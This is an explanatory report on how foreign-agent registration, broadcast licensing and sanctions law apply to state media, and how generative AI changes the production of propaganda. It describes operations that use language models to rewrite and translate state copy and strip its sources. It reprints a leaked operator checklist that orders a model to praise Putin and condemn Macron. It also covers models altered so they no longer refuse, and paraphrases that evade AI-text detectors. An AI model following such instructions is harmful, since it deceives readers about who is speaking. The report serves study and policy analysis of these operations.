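# Foreign-influence and broadcast law and AI-generated state media

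## State broadcasters, the laws that reach them, and the case that AI defeats those laws

A state broadcaster is a television, radio or online news organisation that a government owns, funds or directs. Many target foreign audiences, whose governments have responded with three kinds of law. Registration statutes require people who act for a foreign power to declare it publicly. Broadcasting licences let a regulator admit or exclude a channel. Sanctions forbid companies and individuals to deal with a named outlet or distribute its material. These laws all rest on the assumption that the publisher is identifiable, which generative AI, software that produces text, speech and images on request, has made less reliable. State outlets can use it to write, translate and present their output, and online platforms and chatbots distribute the result to people who may never see a channel's logo.

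### Which outlets are state media

"State media" in the narrow sense means outlets whose editorial freedom a government has taken away through influence, pressure or money. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* uses this sense, which excludes the BBC because it sets its own editorial line despite being publicly funded. In the wide sense, the term covers every news outlet that a government owns, funds or directs. The wide sense is more useful for discussing law, because a statute may depend on funding or ownership, which are easier to prove than control over what journalists write.

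The wide sense does need a scale inside it. State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank, has built one from three tests, which State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* spells out. An outlet is predominantly state-funded if subsidies and state advertising make up at least half of its annual budget. It is state-governed if the government owns a majority of it or fills most of its board on political grounds. It is under editorial control if its journalists cannot make editorial decisions independently. That last test has no numerical threshold. Researchers look instead for editorial statutes that bind management and for oversight bodies that are independent in fact. Dragomir and Jasin (2025), in *Independence Under Siege*, describe the seven models that the tests produce:

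| Model | Mostly state-funded | State-owned or state-run | State controls coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Public | No | No | No |
| Independent State Managed | No | Yes | No |
| Independent State Funded | Yes | No | No |
| Independent State Funded and Managed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Captured Private | Depends on state contracts or advertising | No | Yes |
| Captured Public | Not part of the definition | Yes | Yes |
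| State Controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Editorial control separates the independent models from the captured and controlled ones, and State Media Monitor finds it the hardest factor to assess. The latest edition of its *Global Study*, from November 2026, has 588 entries in 168 jurisdictions. State Media Monitor classifies 493 of the entries (83.8%) as captured or controlled and 95 as independent.

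RT, the Russian international network, is at the state-controlled end of every test. According to State Media Monitor's *RT* (2022, updated in September 2026), RT's operator TV-Novosti spent 31.7 billion roubles in 2024, about $390 million, and 28.6 billion of that came from the state budget. Yet TV-Novosti is a non-profit organisation with no shareholders or share capital, so a law that covered only broadcasters with a state shareholding would miss RT.

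China Global Television Network (CGTN) belongs to China Media Group. State Media Monitor's *China Media Group (CMG)* describes the group as a ministerial-level institution directly under the State Council, China's cabinet, and led by the Communist Party's Central Publicity Department. The group's president is also a deputy head of that department.

The BBC is at the other end, and State Media Monitor classes it as Independent Public. A fee that households pay for television brings in about 65% of its income. Its foreign service, the World Service, also receives government money. State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* records £137 million from the Foreign Office in 2025/26. The BBC agrees the World Service's objectives, priorities and choice of languages with the Foreign Secretary, under a clause that also preserves the BBC's editorial and managerial independence. To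 a listener in Lagos or Delhi, then, the World Service is a foreign broadcaster partly funded by a foreign government, and it differs from RT mainly in who decides the coverage.

Until 2025 the US government's own foreign broadcasters were also classed as independent. Their parent agency, the U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM), ranked as Independent State Funded and Managed from 2022 to 2024. Dragomir and Jasin moved it to State Controlled in the 2025 edition, after the Trump administration had taken direct control of the agency, frozen funds and purged managers. Those grounds concern governance and money more than coverage, and the agency has mostly stopped broadcasting, which makes it an unusual propaganda arm. Evidence about coverage came later. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), in its October 2026 update, bases the current label on reported interference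 at Voice of America, the agency's main network. The American radio network NPR reported in January 2026 that an executive had urged editors at the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise the president. Four Voice of America journalists have since sued, alleging that management required the network to publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

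The label applies to Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Radio Free Asia and the Middle East Broadcasting Networks, which are separate corporations funded by the agency's grants, need their own assessments. State Media Monitor's *United States of America (USA)* classifies NPR and PBS, which serve domestic audiences, as Independent Public. Even one relabelling can greatly change how much content counts as state-controlled. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) sorted state media pages in a large web collection by these categories. With the 2025 labels, 58.3% of the American pages in English came from controlled outlets; with the 2024 labels, the figure would have been zero. Any law that relies on a fixed list of controlled outlets has the same weakness, because the list has to be updated as governments change.

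### Open outlets and covert operations

An outlet's place on the scale does not settle whether its audience knows who is speaking. RT broadcasts under its own name, but in September 2024 the US government accused it of also running hidden operations. The U.S. State Department's *Alerting the World to RT's Global Covert Activities* (2024), a fact sheet that draws heavily on information from RT employees, named the online platform African Stream and the Berlin-based platform Red as outlets that RT secretly ran. It also alleged that for more than two years RT had paid social media personalities and given them unbranded material to post. The department said it was acting against RT's covert influence work, not against its reporting or even the disinformation it spread publicly. RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, responded by joking on Russian television that RT's employees "obey only orders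 from the Kremlin" (Michigan Public, 2024).

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, has tried to measure how much of this activity is hidden. EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents in 2025 of "foreign information manipulation and interference", meaning deliberate, coordinated and deceptive activity by states or their proxies. The incidents involved some 10,500 channels, and analysts mapped about 3,000 of the most active. Official state channels made up 2.5% of that sample, openly state-controlled outlets 7%, and channels with covert links to a state 4.5%. The remaining 86% were only "state-aligned", which means analysts cannot necessarily attribute them to a state, according to EUvsDisinfo, the service's public website on disinformation. The sample reflects what the EEAS chose to monitor, so it is not a census. Alignment also does not prove that a state directs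 a channel, since people can repeat Moscow's line out of conviction.

When an outlet openly belongs to a state, the legal argument is over what the authorities may do about its material. Covert operations add an earlier step, attribution, in which the authorities must show who is behind the content to whatever standard the law sets.

### Disclosure, permission and prohibition

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 aims at disclosure. An agent of a foreign principal (the government, party, company or person abroad for whom the agent acts) may publish the principal's message if the agent registers with the Department of Justice and labels the material. CGTN America's *Commemoration of 55th Anniversary of Ping-Pong Diplomacy Held in Beijing* (2026), for example, is a press release sent out that April on a commercial newswire. A line near the top identifies a company called MediaLinks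 TV as the distributor, acting on behalf of CCTV, China's state television network, and refers readers to the Justice Department for more information. The rest is ordinary official good news. A wilful failure to register can bring up to five years in prison, but the speech itself is lawful.

A regulator licenses a named company to run a channel, on condition that the company follows the broadcasting rules and has editorial control, meaning that it decides what the channel shows. Penalties range from fines to loss of the licence. Ofcom, the British regulator, revoked CGTN's licence in 2021 because the licence holder did not exercise editorial responsibility, and revoked RT's in 2022. Revocation takes a channel off television but does not affect its website or video accounts, which never needed the licence.

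After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU sanctioned a number of Russian state outlets. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) explains that this made it illegal to host or broadcast their content to EU audiences, on social media as well as on air. American sanctions instead block the target's assets in the United States and generally bar Americans from transactions with it, according to the law firm Willkie (2024). The State Department added that the Russian companies it had designated could continue any journalism that the sanctions did not prohibit. The two systems used to differ more, as the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, pointed out: the EU banned RT in 2022, when the United States had only required it to register. Under both systems, third parties that keep serving a sanctioned outlet, such as a satellite company or a bank, can be penalised. Each EU member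 state sets its own penalties, and in the United States a wilful breach can mean prison.

### The evasion argument

The case that generative AI defeats these laws has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Each law puts a duty on an identifiable person or company.
2. To enforce the duty, the authorities must prove that person's link to a foreign state.
3. That person, or an intermediary such as a host or a platform, must be within legal reach.
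4. Generative AI and online platforms make it cheap to publish without any such person, or to replace names, sites and accounts faster than the law can name them.

So the laws fail.

The duty in premise 1 falls on the agent in a registration scheme, on the licence holder in broadcasting law, and on whoever carries the material under the EU ban, so it does not always fall on the speaker. This matters for premise 2 because, when a distributor carries recognisable RT footage, the authorities need to show whose content it is, but the uploader's identity may hardly matter. Once a machine has rewritten the text and removed the branding, the content's origin is again in question.

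The EEAS figures show how hard attribution is. EEAS analysts tied 29% of the 2025 incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left 65% unattributed, although those also showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. These analysts do this work full-time, and an analyst's attribution usually requires less evidence than proof in court.

Enforcing these laws against people abroad was difficult before AI. In September 2024, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of two Russian employees of RT, but an indictment does little to anyone who stays in Russia. Intermediaries are easier to find, since a website needs a host and a domain name, a video needs a platform, and a payment needs a bank. Operators who use AI to write articles for almost nothing still need those companies, though AI makes switching between them cheaper.

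Only premise 4 is new, and the evidence for it is mixed. The EEAS found AI in 147 incidents in 2025, 27% of the total, up from 41 the year before. Operators used it to translate and rephrase existing articles, clone voices, and fill fabricated news sites with text. Some material from state outlets, including CGTN, passed through intermediary sites that hid the source. Yet the EEAS also judged much of the AI output to be poor, with little organic engagement and limited impact, because the operators favored quantity. These figures don't measure how often AI defeated a law that would otherwise have worked. RT's alleged payments to social media personalities relied on front companies and did not require language models.

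Even if all four premises are true, they support only a weaker conclusion. Publishing cheaply does not guarantee an audience. "Fail" also means something different for each law. A registration scheme fails when readers do not learn who is behind what they read. A licensing decision may have achieved its purpose once the channel is off the air, even if its content remains online. How far a distribution ban fails depends on how much of the content people can still reach and how easily.

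Four cases, all of them plausible with current tools, put the argument to the test:

- A state broadcaster takes a talk show that carries its own logo and has software translate and voice it in ten languages. It publishes every version under its own name, on its own site and on video platforms.
- An unbranded news site presents itself as a local paper and publishes in the local language, but its operators work from another country. Most of its articles are copy from a state news agency that a language model has rewritten, and no page mentions the state.
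- A political commentator with a large following at home receives secret payments from a foreign state broadcaster and goes on speaking as an independent voice. The American influencers in the 2024 RT affair, whom prosecutors did not charge, told a version of this story in which they did not know that the money came from Russia.
- Someone in the EU asks a chatbot about the war in Ukraine, and the answer summarises an article from an outlet that the EU has banned. The company behind the chatbot has no connection with the outlet, whose pages its software found on the open web.

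## What generative AI changes in making and translating state media

Researchers have documented enough of the production process to check part of the claim that AI makes anonymous publishing cheap. Operators take text that someone else wrote, use AI to rewrite or translate it, credit it to an invented author or presenter, publish it on several sites, and promote it on social media. AI has cut the cost of the early steps almost to nothing, but promotion still takes money and people, and much of the text never reaches an audience.

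### From a newsroom to an unbranded page

DC Weekly was a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, copied its archive before the BBC exposed it and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September the operators copied stories word for word, mostly from the American hard-right site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. After that date they used a language model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Nobody seems to have checked the results closely, since one of the first rewritten articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and others included the model's notes on the slant the operators wanted, such as a cynical tone towards NATO. The operators also had the model score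 candidate stories for importance, presumably to help them choose.

The CGTN-linked network that the EEAS calls Falsos Amigos treats Chinese material in much the same way. AI paraphrases and translates CGTN articles for about a dozen sites that look independent, often at almost the same time as the originals appear. Here too the operators left error messages and prompts on the pages, and the file names of some site icons still contained the image generator's instructions. Rewriting hid the source of the text, but a domain name registered by a state-owned company that CCTV and CGTN had set up tied the network to the Chinese state. The operators could have avoided that link by registering the domain through an unrelated party.

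Some operations also use invented people. DC Weekly's journalists were all fictional, and Falsos Amigos used generated profile pictures. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm, which investigators linked to RT. The operators had used AI to create profiles, many of them supposedly of Americans, and posted messages supporting Russian government aims. When NPR asked for comment, RT's press office replied, "Farming is a beloved pastime for millions of Russians," according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. State media can also use artificial presenters openly, as Xinhua, China's state news agency, did when it introduced a synthetic newsreader under its own name in 2018.

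A single operation can now run hundreds of websites. According to the EEAS, Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned operation also known as CopyCop, had five networks totaling 453 websites in 2025, aimed at German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. Most were fictional news outlets. Others imitated real media, and a few posed as political campaigns or government pages.

Amplification depends more on people. Storm-1516 used to rely on Telegram channels, but in 2025 it increasingly used influencers under contract. It also shot its own footage of polling stations for the Moldovan election. Other operations appear to pay for amplification. The EEAS found one group of fake accounts on X promoting both Chinese and Russian material, although the Chinese and Russian operations otherwise relied almost entirely on their own accounts. It concluded that customers probably give the group a list of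 posts to promote.

### Inside the French articles

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of the rewriting step. It examines 2,646 French articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 by 84 websites that have since shut down. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, had identified the sites as part of Storm-1516. The study compares these articles with 2,385 human-written ones on similar subjects, from 12 sources belonging to or supplied by the publisher of the newspaper Ouest-France. Storm-1516 had impersonated Ouest-France, and four of the study's authors work for the newspaper's publisher.

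The differences ran in the direction one would expect of propaganda, though they were not equally large:

| Measure | Ouest-France corpus | Storm-1516 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of sentences with a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | nearly 10% |

Software calculates the subjectivity and objectivity scores by looking for opinion words and for factual markers such as names. The Storm-1516 articles scored lower on objectivity in 19 of 20 topics. They were also vaguer and more negative, and one of the sentiment models also scored them as more negative towards the end. One article accused President Macron's government of worsening the economic crisis by ignoring the theft of expensive bicycles.

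Icard and colleagues then looked for instructions that the operators had published by accident, and found such leaks on 50 of the 84 sites. The leaks appeared in 238 articles, or 9% of the corpus. They included the model's commentary on its own task (115 articles), statements written in a persona, often an expert with 30 years of experience (81, mostly on one site), and stray English (42). These counts are approximate, because a single language model detected the leaks and nobody checked its judgments against those of human readers. The stray English is the weakest evidence of AI, since one example, an invitation to subscribe to new posts by email, could have come from ordinary blogging software.

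One article included a complete checklist, on which the model had ticked off ten instructions:

- extract the article;
- rewrite it in French;
- make it different while preserving its essence and characters;
- do not mention other media;
- condemn Macron;
- condemn Zelensky;
- condemn Ukraine's military leadership;
- focus on France's economic problems, if the original mentions them;
- talk about Putin positively;
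- do not write about people whom the original does not mention.

In this instance, the model had removed references to the magazine Le Point, the encyclopedia Britannica and two other websites from the source text, a piece about Jeffrey Epstein.

The ban on mentioning other media would explain why the articles quote so few people. It also matters for enforcement, because an operator who feeds RT copy through such a prompt gets text that no longer credits RT. The source here, however, was a French magazine, and laws against distributing a listed outlet's content do not cover rewritten articles from an unlisted outlet when a state supplies only the slant. The EEAS classes Storm-1516 as aligned with Russia but has not attributed it to the Russian state, so these articles are not proven to be state media.

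It is less certain how much of the whole corpus the checklist explains. It governed one published article. Icard and colleagues infer from the other leaks that the operators applied a fixed specification throughout, and the measured differences fit this. They acknowledge that their two corpora differ in several ways at once. One is machine-written propaganda from 84 obscure sites, while the other was written by journalists at an established press group. They did not test some of the instructions, including the one about Putin.

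They also tried to work out which model wrote the articles. Insikt Group had named models from Meta's Llama 3 family, including versions that other developers had altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Icard and colleagues used a method called RAIDAR, which relies on the tendency of language models to change machine-written text less than human text when rewriting it. They had seven models rewrite both corpora and measured how much each model changed the text. All three suspected Llama-based models changed the Storm-1516 articles less than the other corpus, as the theory predicts. So did two previously unsuspected models from the French company Mistral's family, one of which showed the widest gap of all. Google's Gemma changed the Storm-1516 articles more, and the Chinese model Qwen showed no significant difference. The result is consistent with Llama but does not single it out.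 The overall gap between the corpora was also small, accounting for roughly 2% of the variation in the scores, and with some 5,000 texts even a small gap can be statistically significant.

DC Weekly used a model from OpenAI, which can close a customer's account. If Insikt Group is right, the people behind the French sites ran freely downloadable models on their own machines, where no AI company could cut them off.

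### How much more they publish

Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly's daily output rose 2.4-fold after it adopted AI. This estimate is cautious because output had dropped in the two months before the change, and they compared the AI period with the busier months before that drop. They could not rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, and they do not know what the site cost to run.

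After adopting AI, the site also wrote more about guns, crime and international news, and the increase in guns and crime remained after controlling for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The reported mix of topics also broadened, with average entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread over categories, rising from 0.29 to 0.45. But entropy was calculated within each article and then averaged, so the rise shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site as a whole became more varied. The wider range of sources is better evidence of variety. Before AI, the operators depended on a few partisan outlets whose tone already suited them. Once a model could supply that tone, they could also use mainstream news and Russian-language copy.

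The Pravda network, which VIGINUM exposed in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, writes very little itself. It collects posts from news outlets and Telegram channels, translates them automatically and sorts them by country. DFRLab, a research group that traces online influence operations, lists its five main sources as TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. A Crimea-based IT company called Tigerweb operates the network. The EEAS put its output in 2025 at around 10,000 articles a day on 101 websites. By the spring of 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network*, it had more than 150 sites and translated into more than 80 languages.

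DFRLab traced one story through the Pravda network. On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels reported that Zelensky had told the Belgian prime minister in a phone call that the situation at the front was catastrophic. They cited Radio Prima, a Belgian entertainment station that rarely covers politics. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never took place. Within the day, the story had appeared in French, English, Dutch, German, Polish, Greek and several other languages. At twenty copies per story, the network's daily total of 10,000 articles would amount to about 500 stories.

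None of this clearly requires *generative* AI. Automatic translation was good enough for news copy before ChatGPT, and DFRLab describes automation without naming the tools. It is also unclear whether generative AI was needed for Paperwall, a Chinese network of fake local news sites, which added 108 domains, 40 target countries and 15 languages in its largest expansion so far. The EEAS found signs of automation there, including poor translations and leftover source text, but no clear evidence that language models produced the translations. Language models matter more where the text has to change its tone or hide its origin, as on DC Weekly and the French sites.

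Counts of incidents or items are poor measures of scale for other reasons too. A single generated cartoon is enough to put an incident among the 27% that the EEAS linked to AI in 2025. Most incidents remain unattributed, so the totals for Russia and China are minimums. X accounted for 88% of the posts and other items that the EEAS recorded, partly because it gives researchers easier access to its data than other platforms do. DFRLab also cites a Ukrainian government centre's estimate that 63% of foreign-made content about Ukraine comes from the channels of Russian information operations. That estimate comes from a party to the war and counts items published, whether or not anyone reads them.

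The most ambitious plans come from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to Defense One (2025), an institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly. In 2025 Goldstein and Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University, obtained and published a set of its internal papers, which they present in *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy publicly sells analysis of public opinion, but in the papers it claims that it can reshape opinion on the Chinese government's behalf with a "Smart Propaganda System" aimed at individual users, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The system collects posts, builds psychological profiles and generates messages to match. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the papers contained profiles of 2,000 American public figures,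 including at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

The researchers say that GoLaxy has already run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The profiles are good evidence that the company collected data on Americans, but not that it has sent those people anything. The company also has reason to exaggerate when it describes its own product to clients. If the system works as described, it would differ from the other operations in this section, which publish in bulk to whoever happens to look.

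### The price of twenty languages

A worked example shows where the savings lie. Suppose a state broadcaster wants to publish 100 items a day, of 500 words each, in 20 languages. That is a million translated words a day. The prices below are assumptions chosen for round numbers, not quotations:

- A human translator charges $0.10 a word and manages 2,500 words a day.
- A language model costs $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that it reads and $10 per million that it writes. Each translation takes about 1,000 tokens of reading, instructions included, and 1,000 of writing.
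- An editor who checks the machine's work costs $250 a day, and there is one for each language.

| Method | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human translators | $100,000 | $36.5 million |
| Machine with one editor per language | about $5,000 | about $1.8 million |
| Machine alone | $24 | about $9,000 |

The human version needs 400 translators working seven days a week. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the social media campaign around the 2016 US election, also had a team of 400 and at its height published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Its staff wrote their own material and ran the accounts, so the output per person is not comparable, but the size of the team gives an idea of how many people such work used to need.

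On these assumptions, the machine alone is about 4,000 times cheaper than the translators. With editors it is only 20 times cheaper, and almost all of the remaining cost is for the editors. Each editor would have 50,000 words to read, which takes a little over three hours at 250 words a minute and leaves the rest of the shift for corrections. A tenfold rise in the price of the model would add only $216 a day. The budget therefore depends mainly on whether anyone checks the text, and the leaked prompts show what some operators decided.

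The savings matter most to small operators. Using people instead would take up about 9% of the $390 million that RT's parent organisation spent in 2024, a substantial expense but one a large broadcaster could afford. The Pravda network could not so easily pay for human translation at its scale. If each of its 10,000 daily articles were a 500-word translation, human translators would cost $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year, nearly half of what RT's parent spends on everything. Many of the articles are shorter, so the true cost would be lower, but still far too high for a site that few people visit.

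An older way to localize content is to let foreign media do it. *The Kremlin's Expanding Media Conglomerate 2026* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, traces the agreements through which Russian outlets share their content with local partners. The institute is a Washington think tank that favours countering Russia's media expansion. TASS claims partnerships with 200 outlets in 114 countries. Since 2022, TV BRICS, a Moscow-based network that redistributes its partners' material, has signed at least 44 agreements, and Russian media have signed at least 14 with Chinese counterparts. Partners range from state agencies such as Xinhua to a newspaper in Bangladesh.

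An agreement of this kind provides a local outlet with a name and an existing audience, which a language model cannot. Some outlets republish the material without any agreement. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news channel, found the Czech site CZ24 copying articles from RT and the Slovak site Hlavný denník publishing uncredited translations from Lenta.ru. Readers of these sites get sanctioned material from a source they may have followed for years.

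Partnerships bring more allies than a network of automated websites does, but they are also easier for governments to disrupt because they involve offices and signed agreements. Azerbaijan closed the office of Rossiya Segodnya, Sputnik's parent, in February 2025, and Sputnik stopped operating there that July. In February 2026 Armenia's parliament gave its broadcasting regulator more power to block foreign programmes that meddle in politics. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, admitted in March 2026 that Russia was "rapidly losing" its tools for propaganda abroad, especially in neighbouring countries.

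Russia is pursuing both methods. Sputnik opened an editorial centre in Addis Ababa in 2025 for its first service in Amharic, and it plans one in Urdu by the end of 2026. ISW lists translators among the expenses that could limit the whole effort if money runs short. Machine translation would reduce that expense, but it would do less for others ISW mentions, such as training, broadcasting equipment and advertising. Russian outlets invest heavily in foreign journalists. Rossiya Segodnya says its training programme, SputnikPro, had taught more than 12,700 people by 2025. ISW titled a 2026 report *The Kremlin is Cultivating an AI-Trained Global Media Cadre for Lasting Influence*, so the two approaches may be converging.

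### Readers and persuasion

Machine-written propaganda can persuade readers. In an experiment reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), Americans read either real foreign propaganda articles or versions written by GPT-3, a model that is now several generations old. According to the summary in *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's text agreed with its main claim, against 24.4% of a control group. When people edited the prompts or selected the output, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals.

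Wack and colleagues tested this on an actual operation. They showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine from DC Weekly, drawn from ten published before the site switched to AI and ten published after. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older, copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. The operators had more than doubled their output with no measurable loss of quality, but the individual articles were no more persuasive than before.

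A common worry is that AI lets one operator look like many people. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, with 1,200 participants and posts from two American disinformation campaigns, about the 2020 election and COVID-19. Some participants saw the same message repeated word for word, some saw paraphrases by ChatGPT, and a control group saw unrelated posts. Compared with the control group, those who saw the paraphrases thought more people shared the campaign's general view. Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the claims overall, although an exploratory analysis found that the paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. A direct comparison of paraphrasing with copying found little difference on most measures. However, leading AI-text detectors failed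 to recognise the paraphrases, which helps an operator get past a platform's filters whether or not the posts persuade anyone.

Jose and colleagues studied the text that models produce, not its effect on readers. When they asked three models for propaganda, their detection software classified 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. Telling GPT-4o beforehand to refuse made no real difference. Retraining Llama reduced the behaviour substantially, but this helps only if the operator uses the retrained version.

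All these experiments put the text in front of a reader, which real operations struggle to do. Individual networks show the same weak engagement that the EEAS reported overall. Falsos Amigos has Facebook pages with thousands of followers, but the pages' posts draw almost no reaction. RRN, a Russian brand of fake news sites, published about 15 articles a week, and nearly all of its apparent engagement was artificial. REST Media, an anonymous "analytical" site with links to the Russian military blog Rybar, used Storm-1516's distribution network for a long time. Yet according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*, a newsletter on Russian influence operations, most of REST Media's articles had fewer than a thousand views. The site closed in March 2026, blaming "sustained and coordinated pressure".

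The EEAS suspects that the Pravda network publishes partly to get its claims into the data that chatbots learn from, a goal that does not depend on how many people visit its sites.

Elections are a rougher test of AI material's effect. The EEAS expected Armenia to be a main target before its June 2026 election, and in August DFRLab reported that Armenian media had been resilient to Russian-origin content. In Hungary's April 2026 election, AI-heavy campaigning supported the losing side. Results like these rule out the idea that AI material is decisive, but they don't show that it had no effect, because a campaign can move some voters and still lose.

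Storm-1516 is the only operation the EEAS followed that managed to enter genuine public debate. Its items draw from 5,000 to 4 million views, a range too wide to show how a typical one performs. It is also the one that pays influencers and stages its own videos. The EEAS judged that ordinary viewers could easily tell its AI-generated videos were fake, which suggests that the people it pays account for much of its reach.

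DC Weekly's best-known success, a false story that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, fits the same pattern. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted fictions. The thousands of rewritten news items around them probably served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper to anyone who followed a link to the yacht story. If so, page views for the AI articles don't measure most of their value to the operators.

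## Registration: who counts as an agent of a foreign state

Registration laws treat an article the same way whether a journalist or a language model wrote it. The duty to declare depends on who published it, on whose behalf, and usually on which country that person was working in. AI therefore does less direct damage to these laws than one might expect. Their main weakness, which predates AI, is that authorities can enforce them only against people they can identify and bring before a court.

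### The elements of the American statute

Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), reproduced in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, a person is a foreign agent if they act for a foreign principal, have a close enough connection to it, and do one of several listed kinds of work within the United States. Some people who meet all these conditions are exempt from registration.

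Foreign principals include governments and any organisation set up under foreign law. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that RT belongs to the Russian state, because its operator, TV-Novosti, qualifies as a Russian organisation. The state's role matters at a later stage, because agents lose the exemption for ordinary commercial work if they directly promote a foreign government's political interests.

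An agent must act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal. The word "request" makes this much wider than agency in ordinary law, where the principal must have a right to control the agent. Several lawyers and organisations urged the Justice Department to adopt the ordinary definition. The department refused in its proposed rule of January 2025, *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations*, relying on an appeal court's 1982 decision about the Irish Northern Aid Committee, an American group that raised money for Irish republicans. The court's test was whether the relationship called for registration, given that the purpose of the Act is to inform the public. The court also placed a "request" somewhere between a command and a plea, so a writer does not become an agent merely because a foreign official hopes for a friendly article.

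A person can also be an agent under the statute by acting at the request of an intermediary that a foreign principal finances in whole or in major part. Under this wording, the funding alone does not make the intermediary an agent, but it can make the intermediary's requests count as the principal's.

The listed work includes political activities, meaning attempts to influence American officials or any part of the public on US policy or a foreign government's interests. It also includes lobbying, handling money for the principal, and acting as a "publicity agent" or an "information-service employee". A publicity agent is anyone who publishes information of any kind, and an information-service employee is anyone who supplies accounts of conditions in a foreign country. Neither definition mentions an intention to influence politics, so on a literal reading they cover someone in Chicago who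 writes up Chinese economic news for Xinhua.

The Justice Department has applied the law more narrowly. FARA.us, a reference site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, quotes the department's position that a state-controlled outlet probably need not register unless it uses its American reporting to manage perceptions or influence policy. That position presumably explains why the BBC has not had to register, but it leaves the decision largely to officials.

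"Within the United States" is the condition that matters most for online media. An agent can meet it "directly or through any other person", so an editor in Moscow who works through an American company is covered, but one who works only through a website has a good argument that all the work happened in Russia.

News organisations have their own exclusion. To qualify, an organisation must be set up under American law, or be a periodical published in the United States that has filed the required information with the Postal Service. It must do genuine journalism, American citizens must own at least 80% of it, and all its officers and directors must be American citizens. No foreign principal may own, direct, supervise, control, subsidise or finance it, or determine any of its policies, so even a company owned entirely by Americans does not qualify if it takes a foreign broadcaster's subsidy.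 The Department of Justice has confirmed that online outlets can qualify, although they cannot use the Postal Service route.

Agents who have to register under FARA must also label each item of "informational materials" they distribute with a conspicuous statement that they are distributing it for the foreign principal. If two or more people receive the item, the agent must also file copies with the department within 48 hours. According to the law firm Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), failing to label properly can bring six months in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. A wilful failure to register can bring a prison sentence and a fine of up to $250,000. Wilful here means that the person acted intentionally and knew that the law prohibited the conduct.

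### RT America, CGTN America and Xinhua register

For most of the statute's history, the Justice Department hardly enforced it. The department brought only seven criminal prosecutions between 1966 and 2016, according to *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*, and by 2014 active registrations had fallen 60% from their peak in the late 1980s. Russian interference in the 2016 election changed the department's priorities, and RT was an early target.

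The Justice Department told RT's American operation in 2017 that it had engaged in political activities and acted as a publicity agent. In a letter quoted by FARA.us, the department called RT's Russian parent the Russian government's "principal international propaganda outlet". T&R Productions, the Washington company that made RT America's programmes, registered that November. The companies behind Sputnik's radio broadcasts registered later, but one of them, RM Broadcasting of Florida, went to court first. It argued that it only resold airtime, buying it from a Washington radio station and selling it to Sputnik's parent, Rossiya Segodnya. In 2019 a federal judge ruled that the company had to register because FARA does not require agency in the ordinary legal sense. An intermediary can therefore be an agent without producing any content itself, if it has agreed to carry a foreign principal's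 programmes.

CGTN America received a similar letter and registered in February 2019. It did so "out of an abundance of caution", FARA.us reports, and still maintained that it was editorially independent. At about the same time, the department told Xinhua to register, but Xinhua's North American office did not file until May 2021, when it disclosed several million dollars of funding from Beijing.

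The department also told AJ+, the online video channel of Qatar's Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. AJ+ did not register, and the department did not sue. FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025* (2025) describes this as apparently the only such letter that led to neither a registration nor a lawsuit. The department cannot put an outlet on the register itself. If the outlet refuses to register, officials must seek an injunction or prosecute.

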